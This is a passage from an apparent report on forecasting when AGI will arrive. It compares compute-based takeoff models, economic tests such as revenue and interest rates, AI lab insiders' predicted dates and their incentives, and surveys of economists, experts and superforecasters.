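The Full Takeoff Model and *GATE* both take the amount of compute AGI needs as an input, and they set it by the same method as Bio Anchors. Unlike Bio Anchors, they also model the years before developers reach that amount, when AI can already do part of the economy's work.

*GATE* ranks tasks by the effective compute it takes to train an AI that can do them. The user chooses the target, which is the compute needed to automate every task, and a "FLOP gap", which is the distance between the target and the point where automation starts to spread. Within the gap, each order of magnitude automates the same share of tasks. Suppose the target is 10³² FLOP, the gap is four orders of magnitude, and machines already do 10% of tasks. The share stays at 10% up to 10²⁸ FLOP. AI can do 55% of tasks at 10³⁰ FLOP and all of them at 10³² FLOP.

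As with reasoning models, more computing time on each task can make up for some training. In one of Epoch AI's examples, a hundred times more computing per task makes a model trained with 10³⁰ FLOP as capable as one trained with 10³¹. *GATE* divides the computing power assigned to a task by the amount needed to match one worker. The result is a number of "digital workers", which is used to check whether there are enough chips to replace the people doing the task.

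Research follows the same equation as in the model by Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, but with spending in place of experimental compute:

growth rate of software efficiency = θ × S^(−φ) × I^λ

Here S is the efficiency reached so far, I is spending on research, θ is a constant, and φ, like β in the earlier model, measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. With φ = 1 and λ = 0.5, every doubling of efficiency halves the growth that a given budget buys, and the budget has to quadruple to restore it. Progress in chips follows the same kind of equation, except that a better chip design only helps with new purchases, while better software improves every chip already installed.

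AI can offset the growing difficulty of research by doing some of it. In *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*, Davidson guessed that AI able to do 20% of the economy's cognitive tasks would speed up AI research by a factor of 1.3 on conservative assumptions and 1.8 on more aggressive ones. In his simulations, AI's help with research cut the time it took to go from 20% to 100% of tasks by a factor of about 2.5. He also assumed that investors would start spending much more once AI had automated about 6% of tasks. In *GATE*, automation instead speeds up AI progress by enlarging the economy, which leaves more money for chips and research.

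If AGI requires less compute, it arrives sooner, and AI also takes less time to go from performing 20% of tasks to performing 100%. Davidson gave a 25% chance that this would take under a year with his median requirement of 10³⁶ FLOP, and a 40% chance with 10³¹ FLOP. One reason is that developers who reach 20% early can still increase their compute quickly by using a larger share of the world's chips.

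The assumed shape of the automation curve can also produce odd results. In the interactive version of Davidson's model, widening the gap between the compute needed for 20% of tasks and for the hardest tasks spreads out all the other thresholds too. Suppose a forecaster raises the requirement for the hardest tasks from 10³⁶ to 10³⁹ FLOP but leaves the requirement for 20% of tasks at 10³². The requirement for 5% of tasks then falls about twelvefold, although the forecaster has learned nothing about easy tasks, and investors start to increase AI spending rapidly about two and a half years sooner.

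*GATE* assumes that a single planner decides all investment, aims to make society as well off as possible over time and, in the basic version, knows in advance how automation will unfold. Real investors are less sure of the future and keep only part of the benefit, so Epoch AI provides optional settings for both. The model leaves out shortages of training data, which could make its dates too early. *GATE* also cites research suggesting that delays in moving data between chips could severely limit training beyond 10²⁸ to 10³¹ FLOP, a range that the largest runs may enter before 2030. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) reports that the median settings give AGI in 2034.

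### Rerunning Davidson's model

John Crox's 2025 rerun of the Full Takeoff Model moved its date from 2040 to a mean of 2030. Faster growth explains only part of the difference.

Effective compute grew about 2.5-fold a year in the original interactive model, and Crox used Epoch AI's figures to raise this to about 12-fold. That change alone moved the date from 2040 to late 2034.

Crox also lowered the compute target. He estimated that the best AI systems of 2024 had taken about 10²⁷ FLOP of effective compute to train and could automate 2.5% of the tasks in AI research. On Davidson's curve, getting from 2.5% to 100% takes about 5.3 orders of magnitude more effective compute, so the target becomes 2 × 10³² FLOP, nearly four orders of magnitude below Davidson's. The lower target alone gave a date of 2032, and the two changes together gave late 2028. Crox then varied the present level of automation,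 the compute gap and the growth rates across scenarios, and got dates from 2026 to 2035.

The new target is the weaker of the two changes. Crox had some evidence for the 2.5%, including METR's tests of AI on research tasks, but acknowledged that such estimates are hard to ground in data. The figure also covers only tasks in AI research, while Davidson's curve describes cognitive tasks across the whole economy. In 2023 Davidson thought AI could not readily automate even 1% of those economy-wide tasks, and he expected it to automate AI research well before the rest. A target based on research tasks is therefore probably too low for AGI. Of Crox's results, late 2034 relies most on measurement, though it still depends on Davidson's original target.

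### Whether AI research can sustain its own acceleration

In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) ask whether AI's help with AI research is strong enough for progress to keep speeding up even if developers stopped adding researchers and chips. They call this self-sustaining acceleration. Progress could still slow down with fully automated research if each discovery made the next one hard enough to find.

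The condition follows the loop from better algorithms to better AI and back again:

return to research × gain in research effort from more capable AI × gain in capability from better algorithms > 1

Each factor is an elasticity, the percentage change in one quantity that follows from a 1% change in another. Cunningham and colleagues set the first at 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both grown about threefold a year. They set the third at 6.5, based on how scores on Epoch AI's capabilities index rise with training compute. The second then has to exceed 1 ÷ 6.5, or about 0.15. In practice, a one-point gain on the index, the difference between Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Opus 4.8, would have to make AI research about 15% more productive.

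Cunningham and colleagues estimate the actual effect starting from February 2025, when Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet and there was no firm evidence that AI made engineers faster. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher, and Anthropic's staff have reported a fourfold gain from using AI, which Cunningham and colleagues consider very likely too high. A fourfold gain over 16 points is 9% per point, compounded. Passing the threshold would have taken roughly a tenfold gain over the same 16 points.

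This comparison is less reassuring than it looks, because an average can hide a recent rise. If the whole fourfold gain came in the last eight points, it would average 19% a point, above the threshold. The return to research is also uncertain. Epoch AI's published guess is that algorithmic progress, including post-training, is tenfold a year. If that is right and research effort grows threefold a year, the return is about 2.1 and the threshold falls to about 7%, which even the 9% average exceeds. But research effort may be growing faster than threefold, which would raise the threshold. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute spent on running AI for internal coding had grown 100-fold in six months.

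In a note for METR (2026), two of the paper's authors call the calibration "very loose" and say they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration. That is a fair reading of the evidence. The calculation is most useful for showing what laboratories would need to measure, especially how much each new model adds to their research output.

Even if the loop passed the threshold, it might not stay above it. Suppose training a model has two steps that each use half the compute, and AI can improve only one of them. Cutting that step's compute a thousandfold would still only halve the total. Progress would come in a spurt and then stall until AI could also improve the other step. Cunningham and colleagues list further obstacles, including shortages of good data and of compute for experiments.

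They also think AI is likely to improve fastest at work that software can check, such as optimising code. AI could then speed up its own development for a time without getting much better at other work in the economy. If so, the date when AI research is automated would be a poor guide to the date of AGI.

The threshold matters most to forecasters who expect compute growth to slow. Below it, a slowdown delays AGI much as in the earlier calculation, but above it, better algorithms could make up for having fewer chips, at least until some other shortage limited progress.

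### Three simpler checks

A forecaster can also check a date against a much simpler model. In *Report on Semi-Informative Priors* (2021), Davidson asked how likely AGI should seem to someone who knew only that researchers had been trying to build it since 1956 and had not succeeded. One version treats each year as a trial and each failure as slight evidence that the problem is hard. If the chance of success in the first year was 1 in 300, his central value, then after 70 failures the chance is 1 in 370 for the next year and about 2.6% for the next ten years combined.

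Davidson also tried counting trials in units of research effort and compute instead of years. Both have grown quickly, so many more trials fall in the near future, and his overall estimate was about 8% by 2036. These estimates use no evidence about language models, so they make sense only as a starting point. To raise the probability from 2.6% to 50%, a forecaster needs evidence that is about 37 times more likely if AGI is at most ten years away than if it isn't. Steady progress in AI probably provides some of that evidence, but a forecaster should be able to say what provides the rest.

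**Revenue.** The *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* extrapolates the revenue of the leading AI companies, which was about $20 billion a year in December 2025 and growing 4.1-fold annually. At that rate, revenue would reach $100 trillion, roughly the size of today's world economy, around the end of 2031. At threefold growth, the rate Cunningham and colleagues cite for AI companies, it would get there in autumn 2033.

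So far revenue is ahead of the faster line, which reaches about $65 billion at the end of October 2026. Anthropic alone was bringing in revenue at a rate of $81 billion a year by then. But every earlier technology boom levelled off, and nobody knows how much revenue would indicate AGI. Setting the threshold at $10 trillion instead of $100 trillion brings the date forward to spring 2030. Revenue also misses much of AI's value, because many people would pay far more for chatbots than they do.

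**Interest rates.** Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and J. Zachary Mazlish made the argument from interest rates in *AGI and the EMH* (2023). People who expect to be much richer soon have less reason to save, and so do people who expect AI to kill them. In either case borrowers have to offer more, and real interest rates (rates after inflation) go up. The usual formula is

real interest rate ≈ impatience + θ × expected growth

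where θ measures how quickly extra money loses its value to people as they get richer, and impatience includes the yearly risk of death. With 1% impatience and θ = 1, expected growth of 2% gives a real rate of 3%, and expected growth of 20% gives 21%. Long-term real rates in early 2023 were nowhere near that high. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish concluded that markets did not expect transformative AI within 30 years, whether it turned out well or badly.

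Investors have strong reasons to get this right, but they may not have thought about AGI, and those who expect it may control too little money to move bond prices. A rise in rates would also be ambiguous, since government borrowing can push them up too. Low rates are stronger evidence against a forecast of AGI followed by rapid growth than against one in which AGI takes decades to spread.

### When a low growth forecast contradicts an early date

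Many economists expect growth to stay at a few per cent a year. Whether this means they doubt that AGI is near depends on the period the forecast covers and on what they think will hold growth down.

Slow adoption is the easiest reason to reconcile with an early date. Cunningham and colleagues cite a survey of more than 5,000 executives, nine in ten of whom reported that AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment in the previous three years. AI improved greatly over those years, so growth figures can lag behind what AI can do. Davidson gave a 15% chance that AI would still be adding less than $3 trillion a year to the world economy when developers built a system that could disempower humanity.

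Tasks that are hard to automate can also slow growth. Economists often object that output depends on whatever is scarcest. If AI made thinking almost free, building a house would still take land, materials and workers or robots, and these would come to make up most of its cost. The growth model in Davidson's *Takeoff speeds report* includes this effect, and in it even unlimited cognitive labour raises output only about fourfold if machines, buildings and technology are held fixed.

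A fourfold rise would still mean growth of about 15% a year if the economy absorbed it in ten years, and a little under 5% a year if that took thirty. Davidson guesses that wide use would take about ten years, so a forecast of 2% growth until 2035 is compatible with AGI in 2033. A forecast of 2% until 2060 is much harder to reconcile with that date, because output would only double by then, and the economist would have to explain why AGI had had so little effect in 27 years.

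Davidson replies to the objection about scarcity that technology and equipment would not stay fixed. AGI could design better machines and run the factories that make them, which would raise the ceiling. Economists can answer that factories take years to build and that people may block them. Cunningham and colleagues note that local opposition helped to cancel at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026. Such resistance would slow growth after AGI, but it can also delay AGI itself, so forecasters who find the argument convincing should also lower the growth rate they assume for compute.

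Low growth is consistent with AGI if the tasks the economist has in mind are physical or reserved for people by law. If the tasks are cognitive, AI that can't do them is not AGI, so the economist is saying that the compute target is higher or that no amount of compute would be enough.

Asking economists for separate growth forecasts with and without AGI makes the disagreement explicit. Suppose an economist expects growth in the 2040s to average 2% without AGI and 15% with it, and gives 3% as an overall average. These figures imply a 1 in 13 chance, or about 8%, that AGI will have taken effect by then. If the 3% is a median, however, the chance could be anything up to almost one half, because a median is unaffected by how large the less likely outcomes are.

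## Weighing an insider's confident date

Economists publish equations that readers can rerun with different inputs, but insiders' dates often rest on evidence that nobody outside the laboratory can check. How far a forecaster should move towards an insider's date depends partly on what the insider has seen and partly on whether building AI makes people better at predicting AGI.

### What insiders have predicted

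| Insider | When | Event | Date given |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, citing its head, Dario Amodei | March 2025 | AI that matches or exceeds Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines | Late 2026 or early 2027 |
| Jack Clark, Anthropic | May 2026 | AI that builds its successor with no human involvement | About 30% by 2027, 60% by the end of 2028 |
| Sam Altman and Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI | October 2025 | An automated AI researcher | March 2028, as a target |
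| Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind | December 2025 | AI with all human cognitive abilities | In 5 to 10 years |
| Demis Hassabis | October 2026 | The same | In 2 to 3 years |
| Elon Musk, xAI | December 2025 | AGI | Possibly 2026 |
| Andrej Karpathy, formerly of OpenAI | October 2025 | AGI | In about a decade |
| Yann LeCun, formerly of Meta | September 2026 | Human-level intelligence | No date; language models are "not a viable path" |

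Clark (as reported by The Decoder) and OpenAI both give dates for the automation of AI research, which could come well before AGI. Hassabis sets a higher standard for AGI than most. The Free Press Journal (2026) describes his "Einstein Test", in which developers would train a system only on what people knew by 1911 and see whether it could work out general relativity. Hardly any human professional could do that, so if he means the test literally, his AGI is harder to build than AGI in the usual sense.

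Anthropic's advice to the US government presents as an expectation what Amodei says his essay presented as a possibility. The advice, quoted in Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, cites the essay and states that "we expect" powerful AI in late 2026 or early 2027. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), Amodei writes that the essay said powerful AI could be one or two years away but "could also be considerably further out". The company gave no probability for either the possibility or the expectation. Clark confirmed in September 2025 that Anthropic still held something like the official date.

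In his spoken answers, Amodei is more guarded about the near date than about the far one. Asked at Davos in January 2026 whether he stood by 2026 or 2027, he replied that it would not turn out to be "that far off", according to the World Economic Forum's transcript. He could easily imagine a delay of a few years, because AI cannot speed up chip manufacturing or the time a training run takes, but found it very hard to see how it could take longer than that. His essay that month, as Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reports, put the outer limit at "a few years" if the exponential trend continues. His argument depends mostly on that condition, which a forecaster who expects compute growth to slow around 2030 has reason to doubt.

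Hassabis has moved his date in both directions. Bove's *CEO of Google’s DeepMind says we could be ‘just a few years’* (2023) reported him as saying that human-level AI might be only a few years off. In early 2025 he told the journalist Alex Kantrowitz that it was "probably three to five years away", and The Decoder's *Google Deepmind CEO Demis Hassabis predicts first AGI systems within decade* reports that he said five to ten. He repeated the longer range in December 2025. By May 2026 he expected AGI around 2030, with 2029 possible, and in October he said two to three years, adding "I'm updating nearer and nearer" (Tom's Guide, *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028*, 2026).

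The middle of his stated range moved from mid-2033 to spring 2029 in ten months, but his view probably changed less than that. At Davos, a month after giving the longer range, he stood by an earlier forecast of a 50% chance of AGI by the end of the decade. Compared with that forecast, his date has moved by a year or two. He attributes the change to progress in AI agents, though as recently as April he listed continual learning, memory and consistent reasoning as unsolved.

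People who have worked inside AI laboratories still disagree with one another. Karpathy helped found OpenAI and later ran the self-driving programme at Tesla. In his October 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he drew on the years it took to get from an almost perfect demonstration drive to a reliable product. LeCun, who led AI research at Meta for a decade, rejects scaling language models as a route to AGI, so he considers any date based on it meaningless.

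### Dates that have passed

In the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic* (2025), held in March 2025, Amodei predicted that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months. The deadline passed that September. Fourteen months after the forecast, Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reported that Claude's share of the code merged at the company was over 80%, up from low single digits before February 2025. Amodei's date was too early, but a sceptic who expected the share to stay low would have been much further off.

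AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) marks that forecast as a miss, along with Musk's prediction that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025 and Altman's prediction that AI agents would join the workforce that year. By September 2026 the site had settled five forecasts and marked one as correct, which was that an AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad.

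One in five is not a fair estimate of insiders' accuracy, because the site deliberately picks the loudest predictions and one of its four misses is an old claim about radiologists that has nothing to do with AGI. Altman's forecast looks early rather than foolish. He wrote only that agents "may" join the workforce, and according to the AI Futures Project, Anthropic's programming agent was earning more than $2.5 billion a year nine months after its release.

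OpenAI says it met one of its target dates. In October 2025 Altman and Pachocki set a goal of having an "automated AI research intern" by September 2026, and OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced on 6 September that the company had one. OpenAI defines the intern as a system that does well-defined research tasks of a few days under human direction. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026) reports that people had to step in on more than half of the successful tasks lasting four to eight hours.

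More forecasts reach their deadlines soon, including Musk's at the end of 2026 and Anthropic's in early 2027. Amodei also said at Davos that models might be six to twelve months from doing most or all of a software engineer's work from start to finish, a period that ends in January 2027.

### What insiders can see

Lab staff use new models before anyone else. Anthropic deployed Claude Mythos Preview internally on 24 February 2026 and announced it on 7 April, which gave its staff a six-week lead. If time horizons double every four months, six weeks is about a third of a doubling. The lead helps them judge current ability, but it would move a forecast of AGI by only about six weeks.

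Insiders can know more than outside forecasters about unpublished methods and planned training runs. Brendan Halstead of the AI Futures Project mentions a rumour of untapped gains in pre-training, which might make progress in 2026 faster than the trend. Some laboratory staff could confirm or dismiss the rumour, but Halstead has to allow for both possibilities.

How much such knowledge helps a forecast depends on which input it improves. In the earlier examples, knowing the size of the largest training run in 2026 would remove about eleven months of uncertainty, and knowing whether algorithms were improving threefold or sixfold a year would remove roughly another year. Insiders also know better than outsiders how much computing power their company has ordered for the next two years.

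Even with private knowledge, insiders have to estimate how much compute AGI will require by extrapolating from weaker systems, as everyone else does, though they have better data. Their knowledge is therefore most useful for forecasting the next generation of models and becomes less useful the further away AGI is.

### The laboratories' own figures

Companies eventually publish some of their private knowledge as statistics. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic reported that Claude "led" 26% of its AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. People still supervised that work, and Anthropic used its own models to rate it. The company also found no sustained doubling of its pace of progress.

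The two findings are compatible because automating a high share of tasks can have a modest effect on progress. If 26% of research time fell to zero and everything else took as long as before, research would go at most 1 ÷ 0.74 ≈ 1.35 times as fast. Doubling the pace would require removing half the time. Claude also helps with work it does not lead, so the true gain could be larger.

The rise from under 1% to 26% in six months still supports insiders who say that their work is changing quickly. Extending it in a straight line would be a mistake, because the remaining tasks are probably harder to hand over. The pace of progress is more useful for forecasting AGI, and it had not yet increased in the way the early dates require.

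Staff surveys are weaker evidence than these ratings. In METR's 2025 trial, experienced programmers took 19% longer with AI tools, yet believed afterwards that the tools had made them about 20% faster. Later METR work found gains of 4% to 20%, which METR thought were too low because people who expected AI to help were less willing to take part. Anthropic's staff reported the fourfold gain in April 2026, so better models explain some of the gap, but the trial shows that people can misjudge whether AI speeds them up or slows them down.

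### Motives and selection

Laboratories benefit when investors, recruits and governments believe AGI is near. The Hans India's *Elon Musk Pushes AGI Goal Forward* reports that Musk gave his date at a staff meeting, where he also spoke of raising $20 billion to $30 billion a year and expanding from about 200,000 chips to more than a million. He told employees that the company could overtake its rivals if it survived the next two years. An early date helps justify such a plan, whether or not the speaker has good evidence for the date.

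Insiders can have motives besides commercial interest for giving an early date. Hassabis acknowledged to Axios in May that he had chosen "a little bit provocative" words because he wanted governments and economists to prepare (*DeepMind CEO* (2026)). Quartz reads Amodei's January essay as a positioning statement as well as a warning. An insider may prefer to mention the early end of their range because they sincerely fear AI or because they are selling it.

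A forecast can be right even if the forecaster has a motive for making it. Jacob Coxon left Anthropic before his shares vested, according to NDTV, so money is a poor explanation for his alarm. Yet Ma (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei and AI whistleblower Jacob Coxon agree*, reports that Coxon and Amodei both expected something frightening within months. Incentives can also favour later dates. LeCun now runs a company that is developing an alternative to large language models, and it would gain if investors lost faith in those models.

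An insider's date may be a target rather than a forecast. OpenAI's date of March 2028 is a goal that organises work inside the company, and Altman said when he announced it that OpenAI "may totally fail". Managers often set goals they expect to miss, because easy ones would not push anybody. Reading the goal as OpenAI's median forecast therefore makes the company sound more confident than Altman did. Readers can also mistake a scenario for a forecast. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project explains in AXRP's *50* (2026) that the timeline of AI 2027 was close to the median forecast of its lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, when they began writing. Later readers took it as his prediction after his estimate had changed.

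Selection matters even if everyone is honest. People who think AGI is close have more reason to join a laboratory and stay there, while doubters may choose other work. If a thousand employees agree, their opinions are therefore not independent, since many held the view before they were hired and they have all seen the same internal results.

The AI Futures Project gives such claims a little weight. If nobody at the AI companies thought an automated coder possible by 2029, that would be a good reason to doubt it, so the fact that some researchers do expect one must be some evidence for it. In an invented example, a forecaster gives AGI by 2029 a 30% chance. If AGI really is that close, there is a 95% chance that some insiders will say so. If it isn't, there is still a 70% chance, because of selection and incentives. Hearing such statements raises the forecaster's probability only from 30%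 to 37%, while complete silence from insiders would have cut it to 7%.

A more surprising statement would be stronger evidence. If a long-standing sceptic inside a laboratory moved to an early date after seeing a particular result, selection could not explain the change, and the 70% in the example might fall to 20%. The forecaster's probability would then rise to 67%.

### When expert intuition deserves trust

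Some insiders say that their date rests on a feeling for the field that they cannot fully put into words. Daniel Kahneman, who studied errors of judgement, and Gary Klein, who studied the skilled intuitions of firefighters, examined when such feelings are accurate in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009). They agreed that intuition deserves trust if the environment is regular enough for cues to predict outcomes and the expert has had long practice with prompt, clear feedback. People can feel equally sure when neither condition holds, so an insider's confidence is not enough reason to trust the date.

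Next year's models come fairly close to meeting the condition of regularity, because scaling laws let developers use small runs to predict large ones. Particular skills are less regular. Amodei told Patel in 2026 that the technology had advanced about as he expected, "plus or minus a year or two", but that he might not have predicted the specific direction of progress in programming. An error of a year or two is small in a ten-year forecast, but it can be as large as the whole forecast period when the date is two years away.

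Researchers also get good feedback on next year's models, learning within weeks whether an experiment has worked and within months how a new model performs. But they have seen far fewer generations of models than an experienced fire commander has seen fires, and METR's trial suggests that they learn less about their own productivity from using models daily than they think. An insider's forecast of the next model's scores deserves considerable trust, somewhat more than a forecast of how that model will change people's work.

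Insiders may have an excellent sense of how fast models are improving, but they have no experience of how much improvement AGI requires, so they have no regular pattern to rely on for that crucial part of the forecast.

Nobody has had useful feedback on AGI forecasts. Forecasters whose dates are too late will find out only when AGI arrives, while those whose dates are too early find out years after making the forecast and can often blame the definition or a temporary delay. Hassabis's revisions show that he responds to news, but he can't yet know which of his dates was best. Insiders' success at predicting AI models is therefore not a reason to trust their dates for AGI.

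Paul Meehl's *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* (1954) reviewed about twenty studies that compared the judgement of trained professionals with simple statistical rules for predicting outcomes such as whether a student would succeed or a prisoner would reoffend. The rules did at least as well in nearly all of the studies, even though the professionals often had more information. Philip Tetlock's *Expert Political Judgment* (2005) examined tens of thousands of forecasts about politics and economics by 284 experts. Simple extrapolation beat most of the experts, and those whom journalists consulted most tended to be less accurate than the rest.

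These findings favour formal models over confident insiders, but less strongly than they first appear to. Meehl's rules came from many past cases with known outcomes, and there are no past cases of AGI. Several inputs to an AGI model are guesses, so the model is partly intuition written as equations. Even so, the model applies its guesses consistently, and other people can change them.

Meehl also described when a person should override the rule. If a man goes to the cinema every week, a rule will predict that he goes this week too, but someone who knows he has just broken his leg should ignore it. Insiders may hold information of this kind, such as the failure of a major training run or a method that suddenly makes long tasks reliable. The information has to be specific and clearly relevant. A general sense that things are speeding up does not qualify, because the trend the model extends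 already includes the acceleration.

### Kokotajlo and Lifland in December 2025

Kokotajlo, who worked at OpenAI until 2024, and Lifland explain in the *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* how they weighed their own intuition against their group's formal model. Each put his own inputs into the model and then adjusted the result. Their forecast dates are for an automated coder, not AGI.

| Forecaster | Model's median, December 2025 | Own median, December 2025 | Own median, April 2026 |
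|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | 2029 | 2030 | Mid-2028 |
| Lifland | Late 2030 | Mid-2032 | Mid-2030 |

Kokotajlo's intuitive forecast was earlier than the model's. He expected events roughly like those of AI 2027, but a year or two later, and after so much recent progress he could not believe that the automated coder was more than five years away. But he judged that his intuitions were probably wrong and mostly went with the model. He then added a year for caution, which moved his forecast further from his intuition. He also widened the range, leaving a 6% chance that there would still be no AGI in 2050 (*AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model*).

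Kokotajlo had private information that pushed him towards an earlier date, and he expected to revise in that direction within one to three months. A forecaster who expects, on average, to revise to an earlier date should make that average revision immediately. Kokotajlo mentioned the information among the things he was weighing, so his date may already reflect part of it, but nobody else can tell how much.

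The model's date still depended on his judgement. He assumed, on theoretical grounds, that each doubling of the time horizon would be easier than the last. With a constant doubling time, and everything else the same, the date moved from 2029 to 2034. A constant but faster doubling time of about four months, in line with the recent trend, brought it back to 2030. His assumption could therefore shift the date by five years, compared with the one year he added at the end.

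Lifland moved his median from the model's late 2030 to mid-2032 because the model left out possible data shortages and probably contained undiscovered mistakes. He had also gone later than the group's earlier model, giving 2030 for a slightly more demanding milestone that the model put at December 2028. The group later found a programming error in that model and a hidden assumption that research would not get harder as it advanced. Lifland took this as support for his caution, although he was comparing his old date with a newer model, not with actual events.

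But by April 2026, events had led both men to move their medians earlier by about a year and a half or more. Lifland's adjustment now looked too large. Kokotajlo's new date was close to his intuitive estimate from December.

Part of his revision was a judgement. Claude Opus 4.6 impressed him enough that he cut the 80%-success time horizon he thought an automated coder needs from three years to one. If the time horizon doubles every four months, this cut saves a little over six months, or about a third of his total change. The rest came mainly from measurements and from his reading of the trend. The episode is mild evidence for his intuition about the speed of progress in 2026, but it doesn't show whether 2028 or 2032 is the better date.

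A later 2026 update by the AI Futures Project brought insiders' reports into the model directly. In its simplest form, the new method starts from how much AI speeds up programming at the leading companies. It subtracts one from that multiple, so that no speed-up counts as zero, and assumes that the remainder grows exponentially:

months to automated coder = doubling time × log₂((required speed-up − 1) ÷ (present speed-up − 1))

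Kokotajlo estimated that the present speed-up is twofold, that a twentyfold speed-up is required, and that the excess over onefold doubles every five months. That excess has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or about 21 months. The result depends heavily on how far a forecaster believes laboratory staff. Staff report a fourfold speed-up, and the group derives a doubling time of 3.5 months from staff surveys. Together, these figures give a wait of only nine months. If the present speed-up is instead 1.04-fold, which Kokotajlo treats as roughly a lower bound, and the doubling time is still five months, the wait is nearly four years.

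The group argues that exaggeration matters less for the doubling time, since a constant bias would leave the growth rate much the same. But the 3.5-month figure comes from comparing a median for 30 of the heaviest users of Anthropic's programming agent with an average from a different survey seven months later. Enthusiasm may also have grown as the models improved. Kokotajlo chose five months partly because researchers he respects thought the speed-up was growing more slowly than the surveys implied.

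He became somewhat more confident because three versions of the model, based on time horizons, on this speed-up and on revenue, gave him similar dates. This agreement is weaker evidence than three independent measurements would be, because the same person chose inputs for all three versions. The group acknowledges that it may have leaned unconsciously towards its existing views. This time Kokotajlo moved the model's date only one month earlier. Lifland again moved his later, though by less than before. Halstead thought the model's forecast was too certain and cut its 70% chance of an automated coder by January 2030 to 60%.

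All three now forecast what would happen if progress went as fast as technically feasible, with no government intervention to slow it. They adopted that condition after finding that they had been making different assumptions. Heads of laboratories seldom say which assumption they are making, and Amodei has called for the industry to slow down while continuing to give early dates. To estimate when AGI will actually arrive, a reader has to add time for pauses and regulation to any forecast that assumes the fastest feasible progress.

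## Comparing insiders, models and forecasting panels on the same questions

Insiders, economists and professional forecasters usually answer different questions, so a difference in their answers may not reflect a difference in their views. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026), a Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago working paper, reports answers to the same questions from 69 economists, 27 employees of AI companies, 25 policy researchers who work on AI, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public. Superforecasters are people with an exceptional record in forecasting tournaments, mostly on geopolitics.

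### Five groups and three scenarios

The survey ran from October 2025 to February 2026 and took respondents eight hours on average. Karger and colleagues drew the company employees at random from research and engineering staff, so most were ordinary insiders rather than the executives whose predicted dates for AGI make the news. Only about 3% of the experts they invited finished the survey.

Respondents divided their probability among three scenarios for what AI could do by the end of 2030. In the slow scenario, AI can do half of the freelance programming jobs that take an experienced person a day. In the moderate one, it can do almost all of those that take five days. In the rapid one, it surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks. A capability counted only if AI was as cheap and reliable as people are today, so the rapid scenario is close to AGI plus capable robots.

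The economists gave the rapid scenario 14% on average, the superforecasters 12.6% and the public 18.1%. Karger and colleagues group the company employees and policy researchers as "AI experts" in most of their analyses. The middle half of these experts gave the rapid scenario 5% to 20%, and the middle half of the economists gave it 7% to 20%. People who work on AI therefore did not give unusually high odds of something like AGI by 2030.

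The table gives each group's median forecast of yearly growth in US output.

| Group | 2025–2029 | 2045–2049 | 2025–2029, if AI progress is rapid | 2045–2049, if AI progress is rapid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5% | 2.5% | 3.3% | 3.5% |
| AI experts | 2.5% | 3.0% | 3.7% | 5.3% |
| Superforecasters | 2.5% | 2.5% | 3.7% | 4.0% |
| Public | 2.4% | 2.8% | 3.5% | 4.5% |

The near-term forecasts barely differ, partly because everyone received the same historical data, in which growth was 2.4%. The AI experts differ most from the economists when forecasting the late 2040s under rapid progress. Almost half of these experts are policy researchers, so their 5.3% forecast doesn't come from insiders alone.

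The economists' 3.5% growth forecast describes the economy some fifteen to twenty years after AI has surpassed people at most tasks, so forecasting modest growth need not imply a late date for AGI. In their written reasons, they most often argued that new technologies spread slowly, as electricity and personal computers did. They also mentioned ageing populations, trade wars, and shortages of energy and chips.

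Karger and colleagues found that people disagree about the long-run economy mainly because they disagree about what very capable AI would do to it, and less because they disagree about how soon such AI will arrive. Forecasts also varied more within groups than between them, so knowing that a respondent worked on AI was a poor guide to that person's forecast.

Even the slow scenario describes modest progress. Someone who expected AI to barely improve by 2030 would still have had to choose it, so the answers can't distinguish an expectation of modest progress from one of almost none.

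### Dates for AGI from superforecasters and experts

The Forecasting Research Institute has asked similar groups about AGI itself. In its 2022 tournament, superforecasters gave a 1% chance that the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm by 2030 that AGI existed, and a 20.5% chance that he would by 2050. A group of about a dozen experts gave 3% and 45.5%. Both groups last updated their forecasts in October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT. According to 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines*, the superforecasters' predictions about growth in training compute have since proved wrong.

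The Forecasting Research Institute now runs a standing group, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives the panel's answers from April and May 2026. Its definition of AGI is demanding. In every mainly non-physical occupation, a commercially available system must outperform a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, and cost at most five times as much to run as the equivalent human labour.

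The median expert and the median superforecaster both gave an 80% chance that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that such a system exists. If that happens, the experts' median year is 2050 and the superforecasters' is 2047. Quoting 2050 as the experts' date for AGI omits this condition. Without it, the experts' forecasts imply roughly a 40% chance by 2050 (80% × 50%), and the probability passes 50% only in the late 2050s.

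By the same rough calculation, the probability superforecasters give to AGI by mid-century has about doubled since 2022. The new definition of AGI is probably stricter, which would have lowered the figure, so the rise probably means that superforecasters now expect AGI sooner. The experts' figure is slightly lower than in 2022, but it comes from different experts answering a different question.

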